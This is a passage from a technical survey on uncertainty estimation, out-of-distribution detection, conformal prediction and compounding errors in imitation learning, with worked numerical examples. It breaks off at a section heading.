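Suppose α is 0.2 and nine calibration examples have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60 and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. A new input with probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) gets a set with one label. An input with probabilities (0.55, 0.42, 0.03) gets a set with two labels, which indicates more uncertainty.

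If the new example is exchangeable with the nine others, meaning that reordering all ten would not change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The set contains the correct label when that score is among the lowest eight, which happens with a probability of 80%. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained, though the sets will be larger.

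The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With nine calibration examples, the coverage of a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 999, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

The same procedure can set the threshold of an OOD detector. If the nine numbers were OOD scores of familiar inputs, a detector that flags scores above 0.60 would flag at most 20% of new familiar inputs. This limits false alarms, but it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

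The guarantee no longer holds when exchangeability fails. If fog pushes half of the new scores above 0.60, the sets contain the correct label only half the time, and the output does not show that coverage has fallen below the nominal 80%. The inputs of a closed-loop run are not exchangeable either, because they depend on one another and on the policy's actions. Some robot monitors therefore treat a whole run as one calibration example and build conformal bands over time.

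Even when the condition holds, the coverage is an average over all inputs. For the car whose network misreads half of all rainy frames, the prediction sets could include the correct answer for 95% of frames overall and still miss it for half the frames on a rainy trip.

### Single answers from language models

A language model can express the same answer in different words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for estimating uncertainty in single answers. These methods came before work on confidence over whole agent runs.

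The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own output. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Long answers therefore look uncertain even when each token is likely. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.36. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect, but the score still mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. It also requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

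Sampling avoids that requirement. The user asks the model the same question several times and measures how far the answers agree. Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia are "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The city of Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28 nats, which suggests considerable doubt.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning before computing the entropy. A second model can group them by checking whether two answers imply each other. Here the groups are Canberra with eight answers and Sydney with two, and the entropy falls to 0.50. The method requires ten answers instead of one, plus the comparisons. If the model had answered "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy would have been zero, so the method cannot detect consistent errors. Ensembles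 have the same weakness when their members share a mistake.

The user can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. This needs only one extra line in the prompt and no access to the model's internals. But the percentage is generated text and is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right, so users have to check its calibration on questions with known answers.

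None of these scores shows why a model is unsure. A chatbot asked "When did the war end?" may give different answers because the user has not said which war. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that this uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer at once, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking the user what they meant.

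## What per-input scores miss on single inputs

Detectors and uncertainty estimates can fail even on a fixed set of images, where no output changes the next input. A robot's monitor is subject to the same failures, but feedback does not cause them. Some occur because a score is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, and others because a model can be right on an unfamiliar input or wrong on a familiar one.

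### Distant features and doubtful labels

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that most detectors measure the wrong quantity instead of the probability that an input came from another distribution. Detectors that use a classifier's features measure how far the input's features are from those of the training data. Detectors that use its outputs measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose.

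In one simple example, a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. The task didn't require telling cats from dogs, and the features of dog pictures overlapped almost entirely with those of cat pictures. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The outputs can be just as uninformative. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

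To find out how much information a network's features hold, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of one OOD dataset. They call it an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that ordinary detectors don't get, and they treat its remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses the same features. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from the largest of twelve networks. A linear classifier only approximates the best possible detector, though. A nonlinear one might do better, and earlier layers may hold information that the last layer has lost.

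Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most directions in feature space are irrelevant to any given shift. Selecting directions based on the OOD pictures raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and photographs of plants and animals. Engineers therefore cannot choose the directions well without knowing what the detector should catch.

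Output scores have a different weakness, because a familiar picture can leave the label in doubt. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. Output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar pictures. They labelled striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, so confidently that the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR@95 was 66.5% for softmax confidence and more than 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy. Output scores did worse still for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but its scores classed at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions as familiar.

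### Changing the model or the training

A Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty can shrink as the training set grows, because its distribution over its weights narrows. With unlimited data the uncertainty could vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When Li and colleagues applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, out-of-distribution detection got worse as they added training examples, until it was close to that of a single setting of the weights. But in Young's example of the hidden bit, more data of the usual kind never reduce the uncertainty, because they contain no information about the unfamiliar case.

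Outlier exposure can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues added outliers to the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier, it got better at detecting most unknown classes, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as blurred pictures or pictures from other collections, fell by more than 10%. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures also affects pictures it should label. For a drone that must keep flying after dark, the loss of accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

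Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unknown inputs that turn up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Even a perfect density model of familiar inputs can detect unfamiliar ones less well than a badly wrong model. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs come from N(0, 1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2, 1). The true density of familiar inputs falls equally on either side of zero, so a likelihood detector that uses it flags −3 as readily as 3, even though −3 is far more likely to be familiar, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model wrongly centred far to the left rates inputs as more unfamiliar the further right they are, and reaches 0.921. The best ranking depends on the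 ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and familiar data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

All of this assumes that engineers want to find unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should instead catch the network's errors. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is right:

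D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means flagging every input outside this set. The term is broader here than in Dario and colleagues' scheme, which reserves it for wrong answers on inputs that look ordinary.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD detection could replace this task. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets with nine kinds of OOD data, covering new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, and used two networks, which gave 54 cases. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. Even with new classes, where every answer on an OOD input is wrong, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it missed the errors on in-distribution inputs. The share was even lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks.

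These figures also depend on how common OOD inputs are. One of the networks was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it misclassifies 63 of every 1,000 familiar pictures. If 1,000 pictures of unknown classes are added to those, a perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors, or 94%. With only ten added, it catches 10 of 73, or 14%.

A perfect OOD detector also throws away correct answers. When the brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures was doubled, the network still labelled 80.4% of them correctly. A detector that rejected them all as OOD would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. At four times the original brightness, accuracy was 37.9%, and rejecting the pictures would make more sense. There is no natural brightness at which a picture becomes OOD, but anyone with labelled data can check whether an answer is wrong.

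The choice of target also changed how real monitors compared. Guérin and colleagues ran six monitors on all 54 cases. One, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such advantage when the researchers scored the monitors on OOD detection.

### What familiar data can guarantee

Could a cleverer algorithm learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone? Fang, Li and colleagues took up this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their definition, a situation D consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the rate at which unfamiliar inputs occur. An algorithm A receives a sample S of n familiar examples and picks a rule from a set H. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

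E[R_D(A(S))] − inf over h in H of R_D(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every situation under consideration, where R_D is the expected loss from wrong answers and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The chosen rule must therefore approach the best one available, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible for any nontrivial H if every situation is allowed. One reason is that the distributions can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 80% of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best rule rejects 0.75 and accepts 0.25. If they are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the best rule does the reverse. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which rule to choose.

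Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping pairs under three conditions:

- for any input, H contains a rule that rejects it
- there is no limit on how many inputs a rule in H can accept
- H has a finite VC dimension, which means that its rules can label only a limited number of points in every possible way

For fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, detection over these pairs is learnable at some network size if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

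Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is learnable with suitable rules if a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If the input space is also bounded and closed, a nearest-neighbour detector can achieve it. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detecting those is feasible.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the situation. The impossibility result for non-overlapping pairs still holds, but detection becomes learnable if the gap between in-distribution and OOD data always exceeds a known distance τ, or if the densities are smooth enough. In the first case, their procedure accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. They suggest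 that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have these properties. But the gap has to exist in the space the detector uses. In the network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes, the features of cats and dogs coincided even though the pictures differ.

### Benchmark scores and the invisible gorilla

Several studies from 2026 show how benchmark results can mislead an engineer who has to choose a detector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, examined detectors fitted with the help of OOD examples. Researchers usually test these detectors on other pictures from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang also tested them on an OOD dataset that they had left out of the fitting entirely. The table gives average AUROCs over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100:

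| What the detector was fitted on | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, left-out dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, left-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD data | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| All the features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. On CIFAR-100, the detector fitted on all the features did worse on a new dataset than one that had used no OOD data. The common practice of tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate results in this way. The oracle of Li and colleagues was trained and tested on the same OOD dataset, so some of its lead over ordinary detectors may also come from recognising that dataset.

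Detector rankings also change with the familiar data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors for networks that match pictures with text. With CLIP and 17 familiar datasets, each detector had an FPR@95 of 89% or more on at least one dataset. NegLabel, which compares pictures with a list of names from outside the familiar classes, beat plain concept matching by 13.1 percentage points on ImageNet but trailed it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. Its list hardly changed between datasets, and the names that suited ImageNet were of little use for digits.

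A mistake in building a benchmark can make a detector look much worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on scanned documents that counted memos as OOD, although the network had trained on memos. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, below chance. Retraining the network without memos raised it to 0.911. The mistake left a recognisable pattern, in which a classifier given the labels separated the memos perfectly while ordinary detectors did badly. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard dataset pairs and found it only in CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but attributes it there to the difficulty of the pair, not to the same mistake.

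In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that average scores hide a bias: detectors can be better at catching unusual marks when their colour is similar to that of the object being classified. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. They trained networks to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, and tested detectors on pictures with ink marks. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. This runs against the usual assumption that the inputs most like the training data are the hardest to detect.

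When the researchers recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, most detectors again did worse on colours unlike those of the lesions, so the effect was not only due to which pictures happened to contain which colours. In a separate test on chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, the detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to find.

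Across the two sets of skin pictures, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods based mainly on outputs when the colour was unlike that of the lesions. Anthony and colleagues trace the larger drop to directions in which the features of familiar pictures vary a lot. Colour changes tend to lie along these directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap on ink marks for several methods. Anthony and colleagues identified these five directions using pictures with colour charts, so they needed examples of coloured objects but not of the ink itself.

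Output methods are not the safer choice, despite their smaller drop. On charts in colours unlike the lesions, ten of the 13 output methods had an AUROC below 0.70, whereas seven of the 17 feature methods stayed above 0.90.

### How far the criticism reaches

Broad pretraining helps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a network trained on more varied pictures has more features for telling new classes apart. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues got 18.8% on the same collection, using a newer network and the best of 21 detectors. But that network was also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn, so its training data probably included some of the "unknown" classes. Pretraining helped less on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures that Rozumnyi and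 colleagues collected. With its best detector, a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of them, and a network with 6.7 billion weights, pretrained on about 1.7 billion pictures, still accepted almost two-thirds.

Detectors catch some shifts reliably. With the network that scored 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, the best FPR@95 was 5.8% on OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs, and even lower on plants. In the skin pictures, detectors easily found colour charts of any colour that covered more than a tenth of the image. These results fit the theory that detection is feasible when a clear gap separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. However, they somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one in advance.

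A detector can also be useful without a principled basis. Li and colleagues' argument rules out a score that works for every shift, but a distance or a confidence value may still track the particular faults an engineer expects. The engineer has to test the score on those faults to find out.

Detectors can also combine imperfect scores. De la Jara and colleagues take a detector's score and two other measures of how well a picture matches the names, convert each to a percentile among familiar pictures, and use the lowest. This method needs no OOD examples and cut the average FPR@95 of plain concept matching from 42.6% to 30.5%.

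Guérin and colleagues likewise expect most existing detectors to work as error monitors without modification, but they suggest one easy improvement. A network usually gets a few of its own training examples wrong; one CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 127 of 50,000. Leaving these examples out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

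## How small errors grow when a network acts on its own results

How much errors compound over a run depends on the network's accuracy and on how the rest of the loop responds to a deviation, so two equally accurate networks can end their runs in very different states.

### One error, three outcomes

Let xₜ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane after t steps. At each step the loop multiplies the existing deviation by r, and the network adds an error of 0.01:

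xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ + 0.01

If the car starts at the centre, its deviation after T steps is the sum of T errors, each multiplied by r once for every step since it occurred:

x_T = 0.01 (1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹)

For r = 1 this equals 0.01 T, and otherwise it equals 0.01 (rᵀ − 1)/(r − 1).

| r | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
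| 1.05 | 0.13 | 2.09 | 26.1 |

The network adds the same error at every step in all three rows, so a monitor that measured only that error would give the same reading for all three. The largest deviation is only about twice the smallest after ten steps, but about 260 times the smallest after 100. By then, the error from the first step has shrunk to 0.0000003 with r = 0.9 and grown to 1.25 with r = 1.05.

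Errors that vary in direction do less harm, because they partly cancel. If the network errs by 0.01 to the left or right at random, the standard deviation of the car's position after 100 steps is 0.02 for r = 0.9, 0.10 for r = 1 and 4.1 for r = 1.05. The growth is slower, but whether it stops still depends on r.

r depends on both the car and the policy. Suppose the deviation would grow by 5% per step without correction, and a driver steers back by k times the deviation, so that r = 1.05 − k. A driver with k = 0.15 has r = 0.9. Now suppose a network learns from recordings of a driver so good that the car never leaves the centre. The recordings contain no corrections, because k × 0 = 0 for any k. The network can match them perfectly and still learn k = 0, and then its first small error will grow by 5% per step.

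### Why the cost can grow with the square of the run

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how badly such a policy can do when it acts for itself. Suppose that a run has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert in a share e of the expert's states. The limit follows from three observations:

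1. Until its first mistake, the policy follows the expert's path and incurs the same cost.
2. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is at most eₜ, the policy's error rate on the states that the expert reaches at that step.
3. After a mistake at step t, the worst possible outcome is an extra cost of 1 on that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 in total.

Adding up the steps gives

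extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ eₜ = eT²

because the eₜ average e and so add up to eT. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 10 for a run of 100 steps and 40 for a run of 200. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the sum comes to about half as much.

Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of this growth, in which a policy predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its previous prediction as input. One mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula for this example gives an average of 4.7 wrong predictions in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If the policy always received the correct previous item, it would average 0.1 in 100 steps and 1 in 1,000.

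The square comes from the pessimistic third observation, that a single mistake ruins the rest of the run. Ross and colleagues replace it with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine a run in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Giving the policy one more step makes a difference only if the two would choose different actions there, and then it costs at most u. After T such changes, the policy controls the whole run, so

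extra cost ≤ uTe

where e is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches.

In the scalar example, u depends on how quickly the expert corrects a deviation. Suppose the cost of a step is the size of the deviation, and an expert with r = 0.9 takes over after an error of 0.01. The deviations on all later steps add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so u does not depend on the length of the run. With r = 1, the expert never corrects the deviation and every remaining step has a cost of 0.01, so u grows in proportion to T and the bound is quadratic again.

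### Labels for the policy's own mistakes

Behaviour cloning does not control the error rate on the policy's own states, because its training data come only from the expert's runs. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a procedure from Ross and colleagues that collects the missing data:

1. Record some runs by the expert and train a policy on them.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states that it reaches.
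3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of these states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that did best in validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the best policy's extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the collected states. The guarantee is therefore of little use if no available policy can copy the expert in those states.

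Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. A simple linear policy steered the kart from a small version of the screen image. With behaviour cloning, more demonstration laps did not reduce falls, because the human expert's laps were nearly identical and the policy learned little from them about recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15.

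In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies got stuck in the early rounds too, but the expert then labelled those states and later policies learned to jump free.

The gain was smaller on a handwriting task in which the program read words letter by letter. Accuracy was 82% when the program read each letter separately, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter as an extra input, and 85.5% with DAgger. The previous letter was the only input that depended on the program's earlier output, so a misread letter could have only a limited effect on later ones.

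DAgger requires an expert who can label many unfamiliar states. It also requires letting an unfinished policy act, which is harmless in a video game but not on a public road. Ross and colleagues let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, which also keeps poor policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

### When longer runs need not cost more

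Behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic limit, even without new labels. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that a policy trained with the log loss can fall short of the expert by an amount that does not depend on the length of the run. The log loss of a demonstrated action a in state s is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. Summed over a run, it measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of actions.

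The result has three main conditions:

- the policies available to the learner include the expert's own
- the total cost of a run stays within a fixed range R, as it does when each run simply counts as a success or a failure
- the set of available policies does not become more complex as runs get longer, for example because the same policy applies at every step

A simplified case shows why length can drop out. Suppose that the expert never acts at random and that the learner must choose among N policies that don't either. Take a policy that departs from the expert at some point in a share p of the expert's runs. The chance that n demonstrations fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). The chance that any of the N policies is this bad and still matches every demonstration is therefore at most N exp(−pn). Setting this to 1% and solving for p gives

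p = log(100N)/n

With a million policies and 1,000 demonstrations, p is 1.8%. With 99% confidence, a policy that matches all the demonstrations will then depart from the expert in at most 1.8% of runs, however long the runs are. Its extra cost is at most pR. If each step can cost up to 1, R grows with T, so this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who hold the error rate per step fixed as the run gets longer, so the chance of at least one mistake rises. Foster, Block and Misra instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can lower the error rate per step. They tested the prediction in two environments, one of them an Atari game, and found that the gap between the policy and the expert did not grow with the length of the run.

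Both results suit policies that choose from a list of options, such as chess moves, controller buttons or a language model's next token (though agents built on language models can also accumulate errors in other ways). Robots mostly choose continuous quantities, such as angles and forces.

### Continuous actions

If a network picks a steering angle of 10.001° when the expert picked 10°, the error is negligible. But if researchers count every difference as a mistake, the network may be wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this precise for curves whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact examples, a learner can reduce the size of its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its answer still differs from the correct one on practically every input.

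So with continuous actions, p in the simplified argument can stay at 100% however many demonstrations the learner receives. The quadratic limit is also uninformative, because at an error rate of 100% it allows an extra cost of T², which is more than the total cost of any run. Rounding the actions to a fixed list does not help in general, because the rounding errors can also grow.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the growth can be exponential even in systems that look safe. They required exponential stability, which means that the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially. After t steps it is at most C·ρᵗ times the size of the disturbance, where C and ρ are constants and ρ is below 1, much as a deviation shrinks with r = 0.9. The system had to be stable both with no control at all and with the expert in control. They then constructed a family of imitation problems in which a learner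 can copy the expert's actions with an average error εₙ on the expert's states. For any learning method that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family has an extra cost of

constant × 1.05ᵀ × εₙ

or more, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A policy is simple if it responds smoothly to the state, uses only the current state, and adds either no random noise or noise that is the same in every state.

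The core of the proof is a pair of worlds that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. With one choice of its constants, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy chooses two numbers, u and v:

- World 1: xₜ₊₁ = 1.5 xₜ + 0.75 yₜ + uₜ and yₜ₊₁ = −0.75 xₜ + vₜ
- World 2: xₜ₊₁ = −0.875 xₜ + 0.75 yₜ + uₜ and yₜ₊₁ = vₜ

In both worlds, the state returns to zero if u and v stay at zero. In World 1, a positive x makes y negative, and the negative y brings x back down. Each world has its own expert, who brings the state to zero in a single step. But the demonstrations near zero all start with x = 0, so they show only how the experts respond to y. Both respond in the same way, with u = −0.75y and v = 0.

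A learner that copies this response must still choose how to react to x. If it sets u = ax − 0.75y, the terms in y cancel, and each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in World 1 and by a − 0.875 in World 2:

| Learner's choice of a | Multiplier in World 1 | Multiplier in World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (World 1's expert) | 0 | −2.375 |
| −0.3125 | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| 0.875 (World 2's expert) | 2.375 | 0 |

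The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so at least one lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, a deviation grows 31-fold in 20 steps. By copying the expert's response to y, the learner has removed the effect that kept World 1 stable. The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert follows a curve that the network can learn only approximately. An error there moves x slightly away from zero, and the loop then amplifies this deviation.

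Simchowitz and colleagues tested several learning methods on a nonlinear system built in this way. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its deviation in closed-loop runs rose. Stopping training at the lowest held-out error would therefore have selected a policy that did worse in use. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because they left the system's natural stability intact.

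The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that simple policies fail on some stable systems but not that such systems are common. It also has exceptions. A learner with information identifying the system it controls could use only policies that are stable on that system. Ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's runs vary enough in every direction to show how the expert handles deviations.

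More complicated policies can also avoid this growth. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation x by the same factor, either 2 or −2, and the learner does not know which. A policy that alternates between adding 2x and adding −2x will cancel the deviation within two steps in either case. A policy with memory could work out the sign from the previous step.

Such tricks fail if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, on these systems, the extra cost of every method that learns only from the expert's runs can reach a constant times 2ᵀεₙ, up to a ceiling. With 64 state variables, the proof covers runs of up to about 1,490 steps.

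### Acting in chunks

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before using another observation. Engineers have given reasons such as smoother planning and more time for slow networks to compute. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that chunking can also stop errors from growing.

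Suppose that a system left alone multiplies a deviation x by 0.9 at each step, but that the policy mistakenly pushes outwards by 0.15x. If it observes the state at every step, the multiplier is 1.05. Suppose also that the policy wrongly expects the deviation to halve at each step. When it plans a chunk, it therefore plans pushes of 0.15x, 0.075x, 0.0375x and so on. The longer it follows the plan, the weaker its pushes become, and the system's own stability takes over:

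| Actions per chunk | Deviation after one chunk | Deviation after 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.005 |

All the rows start from a deviation of 1, and the policy's model of the system is equally wrong in each. Only the number of actions between observations changes.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version for systems that are stable without control. Once chunks exceed a certain length, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, however long the run lasts. The required length is usually short because it grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in some imagined version of the system, which need not resemble the real one.

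Zhang and colleagues trained policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions on a synthetic system similar to the one on which simple policies failed. All of them copied the expert with a training error of at most one in a million. Errors still grew exponentially for policies with short chunks, which observed the state more often, and longer chunks reduced this growth.

They also tested a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool. Each network predicted a fixed number of actions, and the researchers varied how many of them the arm carried out before the next observation. Carrying out slightly more actions between observations raised the success rate drastically. Predicting more actions without carrying them out helped much less, so the gain did not come only from learning to predict further ahead. Success fell again when the arm carried out 32 actions, about a second and a half of movement,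 without a new observation.

Chunking worked there because the network sent the arm target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm towards them. Together, the arm and controller formed a stable system for the network to command. Chunking failed badly in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller. An engineer who adopts chunking therefore has to check whether deviations grow or shrink while the policy runs a chunk without new observations.

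### Demonstrations with deliberate disturbances

For unstable systems, the learner needs different data. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to each of the expert's actions before it reaches the robot, but recording the action that the expert intended. In the lane example, the noise pushes the car away from the centre, so the recordings show the driver's correction and reveal k.

Noisy actions move the system furthest in the directions where policy errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most examples where the learner most needs them. The noise therefore does not need to explore every direction equally.

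Half of the demonstrations in the main theorem are free of noise, because noisy runs alone can miss the states where the expert normally stays. Suppose that an expert always returns a robot to zero in one step. In a system with many dimensions, random noise almost never leaves the robot close to zero, so a learner could fit a dataset of only noisy runs perfectly and still act wrongly at zero. With a mixture of clean and noisy runs, the squared error over a run is at most about T times the squared error on the training distribution, for a fixed noise level. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and an expert who keeps the system stable.

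On HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps, adding enough noise to the expert's actions improved behaviour cloning to about the level of DAgger. This took only one round of data collection, and the learned policy never had to act during it. The useful disturbances were large, changing each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 at the highest noise level. At that level, recording the disturbed actions as if the expert had intended them was catastrophic. The share of clean runs mattered little once the dataset contained enough noisy ones.

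Noise also gave reliable gains on a simulated humanoid, whereas DAgger could do worse because its early policies produced poor runs to learn from. The noise had to be smaller because the demonstration ends if the humanoid falls over. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in every direction may not suit robots that do highly dexterous work.

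## Why per-input scores do not add up to a verdict on a trajectory

Sinha and colleagues call a measure of the model's uncertainty on each input an important first step, though not enough to monitor a robot. They want monitors to take account of how an error passes through the rest of the system and whether it affects the robot's goal. Their argument and later work contain five claims, which need separate tests:

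1. A run can fail on familiar inputs.
2. An unusual input can be harmless.
3. The same error can matter in one state and not in another.
4. An alarm can come too late.
5. Calibrated confidence in every step does not give calibrated confidence in the run.

The car from the lane example illustrates several of these. Its deviation from the centre starts at zero and follows xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ + 0.01. Suppose the training recordings cover deviations up to 1, and an ideal detector raises an alarm exactly when the deviation first exceeds 1.

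### Failing on familiar inputs

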